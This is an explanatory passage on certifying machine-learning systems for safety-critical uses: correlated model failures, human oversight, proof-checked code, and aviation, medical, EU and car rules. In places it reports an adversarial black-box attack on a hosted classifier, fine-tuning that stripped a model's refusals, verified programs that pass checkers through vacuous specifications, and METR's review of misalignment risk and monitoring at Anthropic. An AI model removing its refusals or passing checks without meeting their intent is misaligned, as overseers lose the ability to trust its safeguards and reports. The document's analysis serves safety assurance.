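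If the two models' failures are not independent, the probability that both fail is the first model's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second fails when the first has failed. If the first fails on one input in 1,000 and the second fails on 10% of those inputs, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Developers cannot calculate this joint failure rate from the models' separate failure rates. To show by testing that both fail together less than once in a million inputs, they need about three million inputs without a joint failure, as many as for a single model with the same target. This is why Butler and Finelli rejected the approach for ordinary software.

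John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of them. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

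A majority vote of three programs would still have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, averaged over all possible groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

Neural networks trained on the same data share even more of their errors. Yan and colleagues compared a small and a large image classifier and found that both were wrong on the same images about 21% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen 7.8% of the time. Wrong labels in the test set explain part of the overlap, since both networks are marked wrong if they give the true answer. But Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 6% of these labels are wrong.

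Language models also tend to agree when they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote among models that share an error would return the wrong answer.

Attackers can exploit this overlap, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind without seeing its weights. They trained a substitute network on the classifier's answers and made adversarial examples for the substitute. MetaMind's classifier got 84% of them wrong. Because the substitute was trained to imitate the classifier,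 this rate may be higher than it would be for two separately trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues explain that transfer happens because networks trained for the same task learn many of the same fragile features.

Using different kinds of sensor makes failures more independent than using different networks does. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar, so a system that uses both is less likely to lose sight of an obstacle at night. The two sensors can still fail for the same reason, such as a type of vehicle missing from both sets of training data. A certifier would want the developer to list such causes and measure how often the two sensors fail together.

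### Human oversight

A person can also act as the safeguard by approving a model's answers or taking control when the model fails. People can understand situations that no developer foresaw, and their errors have different causes from a model's. But seeing the model's answer can change what they notice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists might have misread some of those scans without a suggestion, so over-reliance may not explain every error. Still, even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, whereas the example at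 the start of this section allows one miss in a million.

Supervisors of moving vehicles also have to react quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers respond faster to an urgent warning, but the system can only give one if it detects that it is failing.

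In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact.

Better models can make supervision harder. If a model needs correcting once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 40 hours a week waits about six months between errors. Staying alert for that long is difficult, and the supervisor gets little practice at correcting the model. Oversight is more credible when the supervisor has plenty of time and has information that doesn't come from the model. For example, a hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. It would still have to measure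 how many of the model's errors the doctors catch.

### Checking outputs instead of the model

For some tasks, a computer can check every answer, so nobody has to trust the model. For example, a language model can write a program along with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker, which is a small conventional program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An accepted proof is just as sound if the model is opaque, brittle or newly retrained.

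Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that applied this to 123 open-source libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the fuzz tests into statements about all inputs, and Claude wrote the proofs. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length.

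No person could review that many lines, but the checker could, and it established that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the result. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and the libraries may contain other kinds of bug, such as returning a wrong answer.

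People still have to review the specification and the model of the machine. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The checker handles about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to judge and trust, about 250 times fewer.

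A proof that a program meets its specification means little if the specification is weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

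Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the result had to meet. The earlier method instead put the expected results in tests, which the verifier assumed to be true. The researchers' own stricter method required every verified program to satisfy a condition from a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. They recommend testing the specification itself by checking that it rejects answers known to be wrong.

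Perception is harder to check than code because it lacks a formal specification. A checker can decide whether a program sorts every list correctly, because a short formula defines a sorted list. No such formula defines what a pedestrian looks like, so another network or a person has to look at the image again to check a network's answer. Open-ended advice has a similar problem. For example, whether a treatment will help a patient depends on facts about the patient's body that no proof can supply.

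Many systems combine tasks whose results a simple program can check with tasks whose results it cannot. A driving system might use one network to map the objects around the car and another to plan a route between them. A simple program can check that the planned route stays at least a metre from every object on the map, however the second network chose it, but it cannot check whether the map leaves out a cyclist. The developer could rely on the program to catch planning errors, but would still need separate evidence that the first network maps objects accurately.

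Proof-writing models could also reduce the work of runtime assurance. The monitor and backup controller are ordinary code with precise requirements, such as the height rule for the unmanned aircraft. A language model could write both and prove that they meet those requirements, and the model itself would not have to be on board.

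## What certification rules now allow

Current rules allow some uses of models even if brittleness, opacity and change remain unsolved. Regulators keep models out of the most dangerous jobs, restrict the conditions in which they run, approve some updates in advance and require developers to monitor the results. Aviation has the most detailed requirements, though most of them are still drafts.

### The draft aviation standard

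SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product will be a companion to DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning, do not learn in service, and have an assurance level no higher than C.

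At level C, a failure would at worst significantly reduce the safety margin and possibly cause injuries. A network that flies the aircraft or guides a landing in fog would normally belong to level A or B, so its developer could not use the standard. A network that suggests a better cruising altitude could qualify.

The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Level C is also roughly the highest level at which flight experience could confirm that a model is as reliable as its developer says. By the usual convention in aviation, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. Under the rule of three, a developer needs 300,000 hours without a failure to support a claim that a model meets that rate. A hundred aircraft could complete those hours in one year by flying 3,000 hours each. For a catastrophic failure, the developer would need three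 billion hours.

The first issue does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That is left to a second issue. Most current chatbots are therefore excluded, because developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of their training. The first issue also omits information security and human factors, so developers who follow it would still need other guidance on deliberate attacks and on pilots who trust the model too much.

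The committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. A ballot that ended in April 2025 had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second ballot was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The use cases meant to show developers how to apply it have been delayed longer, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

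### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA has not waited for the standard. It bases its own guidance on learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to models that learn from data. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the model performs as required, and that it generalises and is robust enough. For a runway detector, the work would go roughly as follows:

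1. Engineers describe what the detector is for, who uses it and where it will operate, for instance on daylight approaches to 20 named airports.
2. They turn this into detailed ranges for the model's inputs, such as distance from the runway, approach angle, height of the sun and type of camera.
3. They collect and label images that cover those ranges, and keep the images for training, tuning and testing apart.
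4. They train the model, freeze it and check its performance on images it has not seen.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, check that the conversion has not made it worse, and test the complete system.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

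The detailed ranges, which EASA calls the operational design domain, partly make up for the missing traceability. A reviewer can check that the ranges include low sun, that the dataset contains enough images of it and that the detector passes tests on those images, even though nobody can point to the weights that handle low sun. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. This proxy only works for listed conditions, so it would not reveal that a detector relies on an image feature nobody thought of.

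EASA also leaves developers to work out how to define the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose steps and a table format for doing so. They tried these on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table, and defined its domain in more detail than earlier attempts had. Such a system is an easier case than one that uses a camera, because its inputs are quantities like distance and speed.

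### EASA's demands on robustness, explainability and change

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to choose suitable performance measures, test the model on independent data and examine how it responds to small input changes and abnormal situations. Developers must also give a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the tested ones.

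Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple bound of this kind. If a detector gets a share ê of n independent test images wrong, its true error rate e satisfies, with 95% confidence,

e ≤ ê + √(ln 20 / (2n))

If a model makes errors on 1% of 10,000 images, the bound is 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. Cutting the 1.2-point margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images. Like any estimate from random tests, the bound covers only new images from the same source and does not apply to attacks.

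EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots need. Engineers need enough technical detail to find faults and justify the design. Pilots need a usable explanation at the right moment, such as a warning that glare has made the detector unreliable. Where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, so it doesn't require developers to make a network readable, which nobody could do for a large one.

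EASA wants learning to happen before release. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rules, the agency says developers must introduce updates through a controlled and documented process and monitor the system in service for signs of decline. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that even a new processor or software platform requires an impact analysis, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

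EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B for now. An applicant also can't claim a lower level for a network simply because it is one part of a larger system. Anyone who wants to rely on a monitor or a backup controller therefore needs an argument about what that safeguard does.

### Two European proposals

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and they are EASA's response to the EU AI Act, which leaves the details for aviation to aviation law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will then apply the general requirements to each part of aviation.

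The proposal covers AI that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1, and AI that cooperates with them and can act under their supervision, which it calls Level 2. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the system makes decisions itself and the responsible person may be elsewhere or absent. The paper also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The comment period closed on 12 August.

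Despite the guidance on Level 3, approvals may still be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, and none before 2050 for systems that people cannot override.

Until the rules take effect, EASA handles each application separately, through special conditions based on its concept papers. EASA noted in its 2024 concept paper that the high safety standards were already pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

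### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the agency prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and begins with low-risk uses of learned AI.

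Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, an avionics company where one of them works. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because the risk is low, since it belongs to level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and methods. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement covers the method of approval, so it is not evidence of how well the function performs in service.

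The FAA has also told industry what it wants to know about a trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended domain;
- what error to expect on new inputs, and with what statistical confidence;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Applicants would set requirements for each of these properties and show that the deployed system meets them. The list addresses brittleness directly, since a developer has to state how sensitive the model may be. It does less about opacity, because a developer can measure all of the properties without understanding the weights.

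### Approvals so far

Brazil seems to have gone furthest. In December 2025 its aviation authority, Anac (2025), issued a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, in connection with a system for Embraer jets that warns of runway overruns. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that EASA approved Embraer's system for the E2 family in July 2026. During the final approach, the system repeatedly calculates whether the remaining distance is long enough, using the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity, and the state of the runway. If it isn't, the system warns the crew, who can abandon the landing.

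EASA probably approved a learned component, but this is not certain because the French report does not call the system AI. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had named runway-overrun warnings as the probable first application of EASA's new rules.

The Brazilian and American systems both advise pilots instead of flying the aircraft, and neither has to recognise objects in camera images. They are good precedents for replacing a complicated calculation with a network, but are little help in predicting whether an authority would approve a camera-based runway detector.

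### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change after approval. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The agency's final guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, including whether they will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version;
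- a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users;
- an impact assessment that weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

For example, the developer of a model that detects diabetic eye disease could plan to retrain it for two more types of camera. The protocol might require at least 3,000 new images from each type, checked by specialists, and the same minimum detection rate as before. A version that failed could not go into use under the plan. The device must also keep its intended use, so the developer could not use the plan to add a different disease.

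This suits retraining much better than a traditional change impact analysis, which starts from the lines of code that changed. The developer has to show that the new version passes tests the FDA has already examined, but doesn't have to explain which weights changed. The hospital-admission model whose bed forecasts got worse after 2020 would have been a good candidate, because retraining it every six months was predictable and kept it more accurate.

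The tests have to be well chosen. Suppose a plan allows each quarterly update to detect up to one percentage point fewer cases than the version before. Eight updates over two years could then lower the detection rate by eight points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the originally approved version prevents this. A limit on newly missed patients would also help, because the average can stay stable even when an update misses patients the earlier version detected.

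A plan cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw. If a new treatment changed which patients needed referral, the model could pass every planned test and still give outdated advice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across industries, also allows planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many listed uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so it is not independent certification. Many medical devices already need an outside assessment, and the same assessor also checks the AI requirements.

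A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. The Act is therefore more permissive here than EASA, which does not allow any learning in service.

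The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and mentions adversarial examples, but it sets no maximum error rate or perturbation size. To address opacity, it requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly, which is a much weaker requirement than understanding the system's weights. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical details but are behind schedule.

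That delay has pushed back the high-risk requirements, which were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The proposal would postpone the requirements until standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make those two deadlines the fixed starting dates.

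General-purpose models come under separate obligations, which cover fine-tuning poorly. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Guo and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, which took a tiny fraction of that computing power. The amount of computing power a change takes is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A company that builds a high-risk product on the altered model would still have to meet the requirements for that product.

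### Cars

The guidance for car makers is less prescriptive. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the data suit those requirements, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep checking after release. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers driverless vehicles as a whole. Developers write a safety case, have an independent assessor review it, and use measurements from the road to check whether its assumptions still hold. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance.

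Neither document authorises a car to drive on public roads. In the European Union, an authority approves new vehicle types. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. States can also restrict a service after allowing it. California allowed Waymo's service and monitored it, then withdrew part of the permission in November 2026 by banning freeway driving after repeated incidents.

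### General-purpose models

No authority certifies a general-purpose language model as safe before release the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, but it does not approve each one in advance. The closest thing to an outside assessment is a review that the developer agrees to.

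METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

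METR could not conclude that the models were well aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples missing from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capability becomes weaker as models become more capable. An aviation authority would start from a stated use and a tolerable failure rate, but a general-purpose model has neither. The authority could also refuse approval until the evidence improved, whereas an outside reviewer without legal powers can only give an opinion.

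### Four ways to limit the risk

These rules combine four strategies, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Strategy | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | No learned components at levels A or B | The safety assessment rates the function's worst failure correctly |
| Bound | A list of approved operating conditions | The list includes everything that matters, and the system notices when it leaves those conditions |
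| Approve changes in advance | FDA change control plans | The planned tests would catch a harmful update |
| Monitor | EASA's in-service checks, California's permits | Failures are visible and frequent enough to notice before they do much harm |

Exclusion requires the least knowledge of the model, and it works even if the model is brittle, opaque and badly trained. However, people also lose the model's benefits in the excluded uses. The other strategies let more models into service but require better evidence about them.

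Monitoring, like testing, suits the lower levels because the failure rates allowed there are high enough to measure. At the limit of one major failure in 100,000 hours, a fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year would have about three a year, so a model that failed ten times as often would soon stand out. At one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would average one failure in more than 3,000 years. Monitoring therefore cannot replace pre-approval evidence for flight controls.

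### Too strict, too lax or too much paperwork

Aerospace companies worry that authorities will add unnecessary requirements. The AIA, the US industry's trade association, wants new rules only where existing ones have a gap, and wants regulators to start with low-risk applications. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an interviewee named Ford, who would judge each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. This is a fair way to judge the finished product, but it assumes that tests can show the behaviour well enough. Reviewers of hand-written code can also read the design, a second check they don't have for a neural network.

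A better argument against strict exclusion is that leaving a model out can lead to deaths. If a warning system prevents ten accidents for every one it causes, a rule based only on its failures keeps a useful device off the aircraft. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that under EASA's latest concept paper, a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. The benefit is hard to demonstrate before the system has flown, so the paper suggests running it in "shadow operations", where it processes real data without affecting the flight.

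The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the authorities may be allowing too much. It told Halldale that black-box systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that calling a system "AI" must not justify a lower level of control. It opposes giving such systems even limited authority to act. Applied literally, its transparency requirement would exclude nearly all neural networks, including ones that only advise. The case for the requirement is strongest where a pilot has no time or independent information to check the advice. An altitude suggestion that the crew can compare with the flight plan is much less worrying.

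The authorities also disagree about paperwork. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. Results from D'Amour and colleagues support this concern. Their 50 networks behaved differently on unusual images, even though the networks' development records would have been identical except for the random seed.

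A certifier can still learn things from development records that tests of the finished model may not reveal, such as that the test images came from the same flights as the training images, which would make the results look too good, or that nobody collected images of wet runways. The FAA's list includes the completeness of the data, which an assessor cannot judge from the weights. At levels C and D, an authority can ask for both development records and test results, and check the claimed error rate against experience in service. At level A, it could not check the rate that way, and the committee has not agreed on a replacement for that check.
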